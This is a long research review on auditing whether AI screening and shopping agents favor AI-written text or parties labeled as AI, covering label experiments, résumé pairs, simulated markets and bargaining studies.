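The 89.6% figure is not a reason to discount the hiring results. It describes votes for answers already known to be worse, and on that measure a judge that chose at random would appear to have a 50% bias. The same judge would appear to have no bias in Xu and colleagues' study, which counted choices across all pairs. Guessing can't explain why GPT-4o picked its own summary over the applicant's more than 96% of the time.

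Guesswork matters more when an auditor looks only at pairs in which the human version is better. Résumés have no objectively correct answer, so recruiters would have to judge which version is better, and they will often disagree. Even the trained annotators in Awuni and colleagues' study agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons of answers to ordinary prompts.

To test whether an agent favors AI text, an auditor should also change the substitute, replacing the inferior AI version with an equally inferior human one. Roytburg and colleagues replaced it with another model's text, which tests only for self-preference. Suppose the agent picks the inferior AI version over the better human version 60% of the time, and the inferior human version 35% of the time. The agent would choose wrongly 35% of the time anyway, so the other 25 points are due to something about the AI text.

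Of the tasks tested, summarizing news is the most like writing a cover letter, because there are many good ways to do it. But the method becomes fragile without an answer key. GPT-5 alone labeled which summaries were inferior, and cost limited the choice of substitutes. The judges may have preferred the substitutes because those were better summaries.

### Is AI use evidence about the applicant?

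An agent could reasonably favor AI-written applications if the people who send them turn out to be better workers. To test this, auditors have to follow applicants past the hiring decision, because job performance can't be measured by comparing application texts.

The largest experiment on writing help predates ChatGPT. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) studied 480,948 people who joined an online labor market in the summer of 2021. A random half got software that suggested corrections to the spelling, grammar and style of their résumés but did not write text for them. Employers hired this group 8% more often, at 10% higher wages.

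Better writing may help applicants because it signals ability. In that case, the software lets weaker workers pass for stronger ones, and employers should end up disappointed. Or it may help by making applicants' real qualifications easier to see. In the 2023 preprint by van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of 10 for workers who had the software and 8.835 for those who did not. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a drop of 0.2 standard deviations among the extra hires. This supports the second explanation, at least for corrections to text that people wrote themselves.

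Generative tools seem to be different, because they can also supply the effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer between 2021 and 2024, using an LLM to score how closely each proposal addressed the advertised job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since workers who wrote tailored proposals had spent more time on them and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

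By 2024, a one-standard-deviation advantage in tailoring was worth only $14.85, even though proposals on Freelancer now differed more in how tailored they were. Tailoring also no longer predicted a five-star rating for the job. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, the ones workers spent longer on were less tailored. Galdin and Silbert also went beyond the Freelancer data and simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In that simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

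*Signaling in the Age of AI* found that human employers began to give less weight to tailored letters within a month of the AI tool's arrival. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, with a larger drop among experienced employers. Letters written without the tool were affected too, because employers could not tell which letters had used it. Employers relied more on workers' past record, and its link with callbacks rose by 22%.

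An LLM that screens applications may not have made this adjustment. When Pagan and colleagues' evaluators saw only the cover letter, they rewarded similarity to the job advertisement most. On Freelancer, that kind of tailoring had stopped predicting good work. An agent that still rewards it is using outdated evidence, even if it does not favor AI prose as such.

*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) found in two field experiments that LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had less influence on human recruiters.

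These studies give an agent little reason to favor applicants for using AI. However, none of them directly compares the later performance of AI users and non-users whose applications looked equally good. The case for favoring AI users could also vary by job, since skill with AI tools might be a qualification for a marketing assistant but irrelevant for a nurse.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

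Auditors can avoid much of the argument about résumé quality by controlling which qualifications each résumé lists. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from real job advertisements and had an LLM write a résumé that met exactly the listed requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger one. The better résumé in each pair has every relevant qualification that the other has, and at least one more.

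Nine models compared the pairs of résumés and could decline to choose. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83% to 90% of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44% to 50%. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, most models chose the better one more than 95% of the time.

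The typical model declined to choose in 93% of its failures and chose the weaker candidate in only 7%. A forced choice hides this distinction, because an agent that would have called a tie has to pick someone.

Declining to choose was harder when the candidates were equal. Most models still picked one in more than 10% of these pairs, and some justified the choice with differences that didn't exist, such as "better formatting".

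Nearly all the résumés in the main experiment were AI-written, so it cannot show a preference between AI and human text. An auditor could extend it by having AI write the stronger candidate's résumé in half the pairs and the weaker candidate's in the other half, with a person writing the other résumé each time. These invented results show how often four agents pick the stronger candidate when they have to choose:

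| Agent | AI wrote the stronger résumé | AI wrote the weaker résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Judges well, no preference | 95% | 95% |
| Judges well, favors AI text | 99% | 80% |
| Judges poorly, favors AI text | 80% | 20% |

The average of the two columns measures how well the agent judges candidates, and the difference between them measures how much AI authorship affects its choices. Repeating the test with larger differences in qualifications would show how many qualifications it takes to outweigh the prose. Except in writing jobs, good prose does not make up for a missing qualification, so it does not justify choosing the less qualified candidate.

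Part of the difference could still come from clarity. In a smaller test based on real résumés posted on Reddit, Castleman and colleagues' models were right 9 percentage points less often on average. An agent may overlook a certificate in the middle of a rambling paragraph but find it at once in an AI-written list. If that is the cause, having the agent list both candidates' qualifications before it chooses should shrink the difference.

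## Experiments that tell the evaluator who is an AI

Controls for quality may miss some differences between AI-written and human-written texts. A label experiment avoids this problem by changing only the line that identifies the author or counterparty, so a consistent change in the decision must come from that line.

Some of the labels have to be false. These invented scores are for two letters, each shown to an evaluator under both labels:

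| | Labeled "human" | Labeled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| The person's letter | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| The AI's letter | 7.5 | 7.1 |

The AI label lowers the score by 0.4 points in both rows, and AI writing raises it by 0.5 in both columns. These effects nearly cancel, so a study with only true labels would compare 7.0 with 7.1, and the evaluator would look almost neutral.

The AI label also needs a human label for comparison, because some models react to any statement about authorship, whichever author it names.

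### Labels on written work

The largest label effects appear in judgments of literature. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin took thirty pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and 556 people then chose which of the two passages better matched the style. They saw the passages without labels, with correct labels, or with the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text carried Queneau's name.

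| Evaluators | Chose AI text, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

The models chose the text labeled as human 70.2% of the time when the label was true and 64.1% when it was false, an average of about 67%, compared with 57% for people. All thirteen models reacted more strongly to the labels than people did. In a larger test, where fourteen models served as both writers and evaluators, they chose the AI text 39.9% of the time with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped ones.

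One of the styles bans the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt used it nine times, while the translation of Queneau never did. Models chose GPT-4's text in 29% of runs when they saw its true label, and in 64% when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label, 18% of the time compared with 39% under the true one, although only about thirty people judged this pair under each label.

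The label effect is much smaller for statements about politics and health. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 AI-written statements under ten descriptions of the source. Compared with giving no source, naming an LLM as the source lowered agreement by 0.85% for Mistral, 0.53% for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34% for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.60% for o3-mini. Naming "a person" also lowered agreement slightly for the first three models and raised it by 0.67% for o3-mini, so agreement differed even less between the AI and human labels.

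The stated source of a text can strongly affect these models' judgments. The label "a person from China" cut DeepSeek's agreement by 6.18% overall and by about 24% on international politics. DeepSeek's explanations suggest that the label changed the standard it applied. For example, it rejected a statement supporting Taiwan's independence on the grounds that a Chinese author would be expected to hold the opposite view.

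Applicants are more likely to describe how they used AI in a sentence than to be simply labeled as AI users. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested such sentences by replacing only the section on AI use in 150 papers submitted to ICLR. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, then rated the versions.

Admitting to AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's rating compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI, though Sonnet and Argon saw only the version about writing. All six reviewers gave lower ratings on average when the section attributed the entire paper to AI. A statement that an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step, significantly lowered the ratings given by Sonnet, Argon and Jev, a model that returns probabilities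 instead of text.

Part of the penalty for full AI authorship may be reasonable, because the statement used in that condition doesn't say that anyone checked the work or that the authors take responsibility. The statement about an AI agent says both, so its penalty is harder to defend. An accountant who discloses that an LLM polished a résumé is closer to the writing-help condition, and a seller who leaves the whole negotiation to an AI agent is closer to the agent condition.

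Leysen and colleagues also simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on a single AI reviewer's ratings. They added the statement about an AI agent to one accepted paper at a time. For the reviewers that penalized the statement significantly, the share of these papers rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when the same papers were reviewed again unchanged. The difference was 77 points with ratings computed from Jev's probabilities, which are much finer than the six levels on the review form. Papers seldom tie on this finer scale, so a small penalty can push one below many others. Screening software that ranks applicants on unrounded scores could magnify a label effect in the same way.

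The evaluator's instructions can also change how it responds to an AI label. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played company directors who voted on 77 proposals, each tagged once as AI-generated and once as human-authored. A board instructed to trust AI approved the same number of proposals under either tag. A board that was neutral about AI approved one fewer under the AI tag, and a board whose instructions made it skeptical of AI approved seven fewer. An employer who writes instructions for a screening agent could therefore create a label effect by accident.

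### "Your own" and the names of models

Chae and colleagues first had judges score sets of story elements without labels. In a second experiment, they added a note attributing each set either to the judge ("your own selection") or to "another language model", and half of the notes were false. The judges scored a set 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the note attributed it to them. The set's actual source had no significant effect on the score.

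All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled "your own", but the gap arose in different ways. Compared with its scores without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored the sets labeled as its own 0.28 points higher and the others about the same. GPT-5.5 scored the sets labeled as its own about the same and the others 0.34 points lower. In a repeat with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

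Neither label mentions a human, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges mark down other AIs in particular or anyone other than themselves. A third label, such as "a person's selection", would distinguish these two possibilities.

When a label names a specific model, that model's reputation becomes a factor in the evaluation. Saraf and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts by all three. Claude's text had a preference score of 60% under its own name but 18% when labeled "Gemini". Gemini gave ChatGPT's text 60.7% when it was labeled "Claude". An auditor who tested only one label could therefore report favor toward AI if the label was "written by Claude", or the opposite if it was "written by Gemini".

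### Whom to rely on

A purchasing agent may also have to decide whose forecast or advice to use. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compares what models state about such sources with which ones they choose.

Eight models from 2023 and 2024 first rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. On a scale from 1 to 100, every model's average rating was 5 to 31 points higher for the human.

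The models then saw ten past predictions by the human and ten by the algorithm, along with the real outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two sources. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better source in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the better source would choose the algorithm half the time. The models chose it about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would commit another crime.

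The table shows the chance of betting on the better source in a typical task, calculated from the published regression coefficients. It includes a repeat from January 2026 with six newer models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Models | Human was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, original test | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, original test | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 repeat | 93% | 98% |
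| Larger, 2026 repeat | 96% | over 99% |

A reasonable prior belief in algorithms can't easily explain the original results. Someone with no opinion about either source, who saw one get nine of ten predictions right and the other five, should be about 97% sure that the first is better. But the smaller models usually bet against the human who had done better. They had no consistent preference when both sources were algorithms, so the word "human" or the expert's job title seems to have caused the difference.

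Most of this bias had disappeared in the 2026 repeat, and the remaining difference between humans and algorithms was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The stated preference for human experts also disappeared. On average, five of the six models rated the human expert and the algorithm about equally, and GPT-5 rated the algorithm higher.

These results suggest that newer models mostly follow a clear performance record, whether it belongs to a human or an algorithm. They don't show how an agent would treat an AI seller, because an algorithm that predicts heart disease has no interests of its own. Asking an agent whom it trusts is a poor substitute for recording its choices, because the original models would have seemed biased toward humans in their answers and against them in their choices.

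### Partners labeled as human or AI

Few experiments have had LLM agents deal with partners who differ only in being labeled human or AI. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) come close in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. Each agent chose one of thirteen splits, and giving more to one recipient always meant giving less to the other.

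When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents gave more points to members of their own group. When the other group was presented as human, this favoritism disappeared and the agents chose splits near the middle. Outsiders therefore received more when presented as human than as AI, and the agents did not significantly favor AI members of their own group over humans. But the points could not be exchanged for anything, and the agents had no offers or records from the recipients to compare. A purchasing agent that has to get a good price may behave differently.

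The label also changes how models expect a partner to play. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. A player who expects the others to reason this through will guess low. Of 28 models, 21 guessed lower against AI opponents than against humans, typically by 20 points. The paper reports that all 21 expected AIs to play more rationally, but this agreement is partly a result of excluding the models that showed no such difference.

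Expecting a partner to be rational doesn't necessarily mean favoring it. A buyer's agent might choose an AI seller because it expects a prompt, consistent reply, or avoid one because it expects a harder bargain. The expectation of rationality can also be wrong. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a similar game against ChatGPT and Claude, and both models guessed 50.

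There is better evidence on how people treat partners labeled as AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points, with real money at stake. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person, and nobody saw their own label.

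In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned £0.725 per round on average, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players presented as human. The difference was caused entirely by how others treated them. When people faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave the human about 3.3 points and the AI about 2.5.

Players presented as AI were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for the others. This difference accounts for about 29% of the earnings gap, and the rest came from worse terms in the deals that included them. An audit that records only which offers an agent accepts would miss most of a gap like this.

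Some groups read that the AI players were acting on behalf of a human. The gap in those groups was £0.148, compared with £0.160 when the AI was described as acting for itself, so people who send an AI agent to bargain for them could lose about as much as an AI bargaining for itself. The data do not rule out a modest difference between the two descriptions.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues that used a larger set of games. Its 3,552 participants also showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that the other player was an LLM.

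### Candidates who trust AI

The main experiment by Mao and colleagues is about job candidates' attitudes to AI, which are easy to confuse with AI mediation. They had an LLM write four versions of the introduction to each of 566 real résumés, in which the candidate trusted AI, was skeptical of it, used it matter-of-factly, or did not mention it. The skeptical version was professional in tone and emphasized checking AI's work and leaving decisions to people.

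Seven models then compared versions of the same résumé. Each score below is the percentage of comparisons the first version won minus the percentage it lost.

| Evaluator | Trusting vs. matter-of-fact | Trusting vs. skeptical | No mention vs. skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 81 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 | 53 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2 | 45 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | 56 | 58 |

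All seven models marked down the skeptic relative to each of the other three versions, but they didn't consistently reward enthusiasm. Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred the candidate who used AI without praising it.

An LLM wrote all four introductions, so the candidates did not differ in AI mediation. A candidate's attitude toward AI does not determine whether they use an LLM to write an application. The attitude is also information about the candidate, and it may be relevant for some jobs.

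An auditor can still confuse the effect of AI authorship with the effect of a candidate's comfort with AI tools. If a candidate writes "I drafted this letter with AI", the evaluator learns about both, and these screeners often reward comfort with AI tools. An auditor can reduce the overlap by having the application platform use a separate field to state who wrote each applicant's letter.

Telling the evaluator to ignore attitudes to AI did not reliably fix the bias. With this instruction, GPT-4o's score for preferring trusting candidates over matter-of-fact ones fell from 37 to −42, so it penalized the trusting candidates it had previously favored.

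### Why a label can reverse the result

LLMs favored AI-written text in most of the unlabeled comparisons of products and résumés, but they often mark down text labeled as AI. The same model can do both if it responds to the style of AI prose without connecting that style to AI authorship. If evaluators recognized unlabeled AI text and penalized it as much as labeled text, it would presumably lose those comparisons.

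People seem to make that connection more readily. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that college admissions staff gave markedly lower scores to essays they suspected were AI-written. The gap remained after adjusting for estimated quality and for whether detection software classified the essay as AI-written. However, the suspected essays may have had weaknesses that the adjustment missed.

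The models may have learned the penalty from people. They learn from human writing, which contains plenty of criticism of AI-generated work, and developers train them further on human judgments of their answers. Haverals and Martin favor this explanation. People and models react to authorship labels in the same direction, which fits it. It also fits the results of Leysen and colleagues, who cite research in which readers penalized AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. Human attitudes also vary. Readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026) reported more trust in a research summary when they knew that an LLM had assisted with it.

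But a learned norm does not explain the bets on algorithms. People tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while the original models in Bo and colleagues' study bet on algorithms that had made more mistakes than the human. At most, those models had learned to express the human attitude without acting on it. None of these studies compared a model before and after training on human judgments, which would be the most direct test.

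Unequal wording is a less likely cause of the literary result. The original labels compared a famous author with "GPT-4", which gave the human text more prestige, so Haverals and Martin repeated the test with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The effect was about as large each time. The kind of AI still matters, since the original models in Bo and colleagues' study stated less trust in an "LLM agent" than in an "algorithm", and more in an "expert algorithm".

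An evaluator might also use a label as evidence when it cannot judge the text itself. If so, the label should matter less when there is something definite to check. The newer models' bets fit this prediction, but the literary explanations fit it only partly. When Haverals and Martin swapped the labels, the models reversed their arguments about clarity in 9% of cases and their arguments about whether a text followed the rules in 30%. Rules are supposedly the easiest thing to check, although LLMs often struggle with rules about individual letters.

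The size of the two effects determines which one wins. In a choice between an AI text and a human text, let $\tau$ be the pull of the AI text's style and $\lambda$ the penalty from correct labels. A simple model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \tau - \lambda$$

where $p$ is the chance of choosing the AI text. With swapped labels, the penalty becomes a bonus and the right-hand side is $\tau + \lambda$. For the thirteen models in the literary study, the two labeled results give $\lambda = 0.72$ and $\tau = -0.14$. This predicts that they would choose AI text 47% of the time without labels, close to the measured 49.4%.

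If the same penalty applied to job applications, an agent that chose the AI version 70% of the time without labels would choose it 53% of the time with correct labels. An agent with a 96% preference, like the larger models in Xu and colleagues' study, would still choose it 92% of the time. Disclosure could nearly cancel a moderate preference for AI prose but barely affect a strong one. The penalty could easily be smaller for résumés than for literature, where many readers care who the author is. None of these experiments measured both effects on the same job applications.

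## Simulated shopping and procurement

An agent that nearly always picks the AI-written description of a kettle might still buy the other kettle if it cost a dollar less. Comparing two descriptions can't show whether it would, because the agent sees no prices. In a simulated market, the agent sees several offers at once, each with a price, a customer rating, a position on the page and a description. By varying these independently, researchers can work out how large a price cut would increase sales as much as an AI-written description does. That amount is also roughly what a preference for AI prose would cost the agent's owner.

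### What moves a shopping agent

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store with eight categories of goods, from staplers to washing machines, and eight real Amazon listings in each. They showed the agent all eight products in a category, in two rows of four, and told it to buy one that would suit a typical person.

For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, changed the ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" at random. They also multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between about 0.74 and 1.35. A higher price on these pages therefore doesn't indicate a better product, so any effect it has on sales is due to the price itself.

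They then fitted a conditional logit, the kind of regression that Xu and colleagues used for pairs of résumés, to choices among eight products:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}} \qquad U_j = \theta_j + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln(\text{price}_j) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_j + \dots$$

$U_j$ is the product's overall appeal to the agent. The dots stand for position, tags and number of reviews, and $\theta_j$ covers everything about the product that never changed, including its description.

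The price coefficient was about −1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and −2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a product with a small market share, a coefficient of −1.6 means that a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 1.6%. Estimates for human shoppers are broadly similar.

The effects of position were large. If all eight products were identical and position had no effect, each would get 12.5% of sales. The published coefficients imply these shares instead:

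| Buyer | Best position | Share | Worst position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, any other column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. Shuffling keeps position from favoring any one description, but the results can still go out of date. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

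Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues also have a poster with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. In it, they report that position effects still differ between models, that a "Sponsored" tag still reduces sales, and that an AI-recommended description can still raise a product's market share significantly.

### Titles edited by an AI seller

The last of these findings comes from an experiment on sellers. Allouah and colleagues first recorded what each buyer model bought in 200 rounds per category. They randomly picked one product that had sold at least once, and gave GPT-4.1 a picture of the page, the product's feature list from Amazon and every product's sales. They asked it to suggest a title that would appeal more to the AI buyer, without inventing features. They then changed the title and repeated the 200 rounds with the products in the same positions.

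The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The standard errors were 1.3 to 1.4 points, so the increases are unlikely to be due to chance, although the Claude result is only just significant. Of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, 18 showed no significant change, and the other six showed gains of 9 to 24 points.

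One of the large gains was for a desk mat. The start of its title changed from "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector" to "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad", and "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" moved nearer the front. GPT-4.1 then bought it 21.8 percentage points more often. The old title already gave the mat's dimensions, so the word "Large" added almost no information.

This is good evidence that small edits can increase sales to an AI buyer, but weak evidence that AI buyers prefer AI-written text. GPT-4.1 used rival products' sales figures to write text that would outsell them. A human copywriter with the same figures might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test this. AI may also have written some of the original Amazon titles. Laurito and colleagues' product experiment is better evidence of a preference for AI-written text because their writer model had no sales data.

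GPT-4.1 wrote for the seller and was also one of the three buyers, and of those buyers it responded the most. This could be self-preference, but it could easily be chance. GPT-4.1's gain is only 1.9 points above the average of the other two buyers' gains, with a standard error of about 1.6 if the three estimates are independent.

### What a description is worth in money

Suppose that a new description adds $\beta_{\text{text}}$ to a product's appeal. The seller can then multiply the price by some factor $\lambda$ before the product's appeal falls back to where it started. Setting the gain against the loss gives $\beta_{\text{text}} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln \lambda = 0$, so

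$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta_{\text{text}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}\right)$$

If $\beta_{\text{text}}$ is 0.2 and $\beta_{\text{price}}$ is −1.6, then $\lambda = e^{0.125} = 1.13$, and a product that sold for $20 would sell as well at $22.66 with the new description. If the two descriptions contain the same facts and differ only in whether a human or an AI wrote them, $\lambda - 1$ is Becker's $d$, meaning that the agent treats the human's offer as though it cost 13% more than it does.

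The same formula gives a rough value for the edited titles. The text coefficient, $\beta_{\text{text}}$, is the change in the log odds of a sale. If a product starts with 12.5% of the market and gains 5.6 percentage points, its odds rise by a factor of 1.55, so $\beta_{\text{text}}$ is 0.44. The last column below uses the published price coefficients, but the starting share is an assumption, so the figures are only illustrative.

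| Buyer | Average gain from the new title | Price rise that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 points | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 points | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 points | 31% |

For comparison, Allouah and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 stars in the customer rating offsets a price increase of 35% for Claude, 28% for Gemini and 67% for GPT-4.1. An edited product title offsets a smaller increase for each model.

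Few people would pay two-thirds more for a product with 4.6 stars than for one with 4.5. These values are high partly because the agents were not told to save money, and when a buyer cares little about price, the price equivalent of every other attribute rises. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to prioritize price, they became substantially more sensitive to it. The price equivalent of a text effect therefore depends on the buyer's instructions, so an auditor should use the instructions the firm gives its agent.

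The largest published values are also extrapolations. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom row to the top would offset a 113% price increase, but only about 1% of the random price factors more than doubled a price.

### Prose matters more when little else differs

In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues showed the agents eight listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the cheaper one 99.5% of the time. The logit model from the main experiment would predict about 13% for the same page.

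The logit is fitted to choices among products that differ in many ways. A 1% discount has little effect on those choices, but it decides nearly every choice when it is the only difference. The wording of a description probably also matters more when nothing else differs. Only the description differed within Laurito and colleagues' product pairs, so their 89% may be a poor guide to choices on a page where prices and ratings differ too.

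Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Their software edits web pages before an agent reads them. They used it on a realistic copy of an online shop, where the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in its cart. In some trials, the software added a sentence below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" They ran 17 models through more than 80,000 trials.

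The products came from the shop's catalog, so their differences in price and rating were real, not random. Cherep and colleagues removed these differences in two stages, first choosing new pairs with equal ratings and then editing the same pairs' pages so that the prices also matched. The table shows how many percentage points the added sentence contributed to a product's chance of selling, for six of the models.

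| Buyer | Rating and price differ | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 | 29 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 42 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |

For 15 of the 17 models, the sentence had a larger effect when rating and price both matched than when both could differ. The second and third columns give a cleaner comparison because the products are the same. With GPT-5, equalizing the prices more than doubled the effect.

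None of these sentences is a change of style. Some describe a real benefit, such as free shipping, and the most effective one was an endorsement from Wirecutter, a product review site. A preference for AI prose would probably shrink too, but we can only guess how fast because Cherep and colleagues did not vary who wrote the descriptions.

They also had 30 people make 1,500 choices between the pairs with different ratings and prices. The added sentence raised people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 points, more than for o3 and slightly less than for GPT-5. People and GPT-5 differed more in how they used ratings. A higher rating raised the chance of choosing a product by 62 points for GPT-5 and by a statistically insignificant 5 for people. An agent that relies this heavily on ratings is less easily swayed by prose, at least where ratings exist, but new suppliers and first-time job applicants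 usually have none.

One of their results complicates the price equivalent. Larger price differences did not influence the agents much more than modest ones, as though the agents mainly noticed which product was cheaper. If so, a text effect has no single value in money, because a tiny discount might cancel it and a large one might do little more. An auditor should therefore test several price differences to find where the agent changes its choice, instead of relying on one coefficient.

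Instructions worked better against expert recommendations than against position effects. When the prompt mentioned that the user distrusted such recommendations, the added ones lost nearly all their influence.

### When the seller is also an agent

The sellers in these two shops are just listings. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a market simulated by Microsoft, gives every business an AI agent that answers questions and makes offers to AI buyers. The simulations had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A typical customer wanted particular dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The buyer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask about anything missing from their descriptions, and pay for one of the orders they proposed.

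Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested strongly favored the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality. Every business in the simulation used AI, so the experiment can't show whether buyers prefer an AI seller to a human one. But a bias toward the first proposal would favor AI sellers even if the buyer had no such preference or couldn't tell that an AI was replying, since software replies in seconds and a restaurant owner may be busy cooking. An audit should report this effect separately from any preference about prose, because the buyer can correct for it simply by waiting until a deadline and then comparing all the offers.

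When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. A record of purchases would not show which sellers the agent never contacted, much as home buyers in the housing tests could not see which homes the agent had left out. An auditor should therefore record which sellers the agent contacts as well as which one it pays.

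Human and AI sellers may also make different offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colors, so both sides could gain from a trade. LLMs then played the same games among themselves, as did programs designed for the game.

Groups of GPT-4o agents gained about as much in total as groups of people, but they traded differently. GPT-4o agents gave more away in their proposals, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. People's proposals followed fairness norms more closely and were rejected more often. The specialized programs gained the most, even though they made the most demanding proposals and other players often rejected them.

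Qian and colleagues never mixed people and AI in one group, so nobody in the experiment chose between a human and an AI partner. Their results still suggest that counting deals could mislead an audit of a mixed market. If AI sellers concede more, a buyer with no preference will accept more of their offers, which will look like favoritism. A fair comparison uses offers with the same terms. The count could also err in the opposite direction, because a seller's software may bargain as hard as the specialized programs did.

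*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets for expert services, such as repairs, in which the customer cannot tell whether the problem is small or large. Four GPT-5.1 customers chose among four GPT-5.1 experts. A minor treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while a major one cost 6 and solved both kinds.

Suppose one expert charges 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one. The profit is 1 either way, so the expert has no reason to cheat. A rival who charges 3 and 6 looks cheaper but earns nothing on the major treatment, so a selfish rival will give everyone the minor one. If a solved problem is worth 10 and half the problems are large, the customer gains 5 on average from the first expert and only 2 from the rival.

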